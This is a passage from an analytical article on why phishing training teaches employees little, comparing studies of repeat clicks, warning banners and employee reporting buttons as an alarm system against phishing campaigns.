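### Why employees may learn so little

Employees in an embedded programme get feedback only after they click. In a typical exercise at UC San Diego Health, about 10% of staff clicked, so the other 90% got no feedback, including those who hadn't opened the email or had avoided it by luck. Staff there got one example a month, whereas guardrail engineers can choose thousands of examples that are hard for their filter and train it on all of them in a few hours.

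Short lessons and rare feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because the training at the financial firm was compulsory and reached everyone. The next phishing email may also have little in common with the last. Learning to look for a misspelt address in a fake parking fine doesn't help someone spot a well-written phishing email about vacation policy.

The same people keep falling for simulated phishing emails, even when the emails are similar. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 employees of one university between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one email and saw its lesson, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After allowing for those differences, they estimate that a click and its lesson together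 raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

The increase in clicking was about 11 points when two successive emails used the same tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and about 4 when they shared none. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the lessons had taught people to recognise tactics. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly page with no penalty teaches people that clicking is safe. The increase almost disappeared after lessons that explained how the email had played on the reader's emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged them to report such emails. But every employee who clicked was sent to a lesson, so nobody can separate the lesson's effect from that of the click, and the university didn't assign the different lessons at random.

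AI may make the warning signs even harder to teach. Rozema and Davis note that AI can write convincing emails without the poor grammar that people traditionally look for, and question whether the Phish Scale will remain useful. In a survey described in Sataua's *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (2026), 44% of security professionals said that an AI-driven phishing attack had got through in the past year.

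A convincing phishing email about vacation policy may differ from a real one only in where its link leads. Employees could avoid the fakes by ignoring all email that appears to come from the personnel department, but they would then miss its real messages too. None of the four main studies reports whether training made employees more likely to ignore genuine messages. Even the 1.7-point difference at UC San Diego Health could therefore come partly from greater suspicion of all email.

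Other measures don't depend on anyone learning. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, some employees saw a short warning above each simulated email saying that it looked suspicious. They clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in an equally large group without warnings. A longer warning that gave reasons did no better than the short one. Because the company put these warnings only on the simulated emails, employees may have come to treat them as a sign of a test. In real use, warnings would also appear on some harmless emails, which might make them less effective.

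A company can also limit the damage after a click. Ho and colleagues recommend password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct website, and physical security keys, which employees need in addition to a password. Yet nearly one in four professionals in the 2026 survey said a second login step of this kind was optional at their company.

### Employees as an alarm

One employee's report can protect colleagues who don't recognise an attack, if it arrives in time for the security team to block the remaining emails. Lain and colleagues tested this by giving about 21,000 employees a button in their mail program for reporting suspicious emails. A second, stricter filter checked each report, and staff could review its decisions. Organisations can also use such reports to retrain the filter, as Sangfor does with its customers' reports.

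**Speed.** About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, very probably including one within five minutes. The five-minute estimate is optimistic if only 8 people report. If each of them has a 10% chance of reporting within five minutes, the chance that at least one does is 57%, rising to about 94% within half an hour. These figures also depend on people reacting to a mass attack as they did to test emails that arrived at different times.

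The researchers put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Both figures seem to include the simulated emails, which made up about 60% of all reports. Of the 7,191 reported emails from outside the exercise, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the rest, about 18%, were malicious.

So many false reports would be a serious problem if staff had to read them all or if each one automatically blocked an email. In this system, the second filter handled most of them. Staff decided only 689 cases, about 1.5 a day, and overruled the filter in 50.

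**Fatigue.** Employees reported suspicious emails at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. Most of those who used the reporting button did so only a few times, but thousands took part, so the company didn't depend on any one person. Employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more than those who weren't. This comparison may overstate the feedback's effect, since some people in the second group had never reported a malicious email.

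Employees also used the button to report real attacks, making 918 reports of genuine phishing emails in the last five months of the study. By searching for similar messages, the company linked these reports to 252 campaigns totalling 28,830 emails, or about 31 emails per report. Lain and colleagues conclude that the reports would have exposed these campaigns soon after they began, but they did not measure how many clicks the company prevented.

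An organisation can adapt by blocking campaigns in this way even if no individual gets better at spotting phishing. It is less certain that it can do so soon enough. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 of their simulated emails. The report came first for 9 of them, typically by about half an hour, which leaves little time for a person to investigate. In a real attack, the other 8 emails would have been clicked before anyone reported them.

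The method is weakest against an email written for one person. If the finance director is the only recipient and believes it, no colleague has a copy to report.
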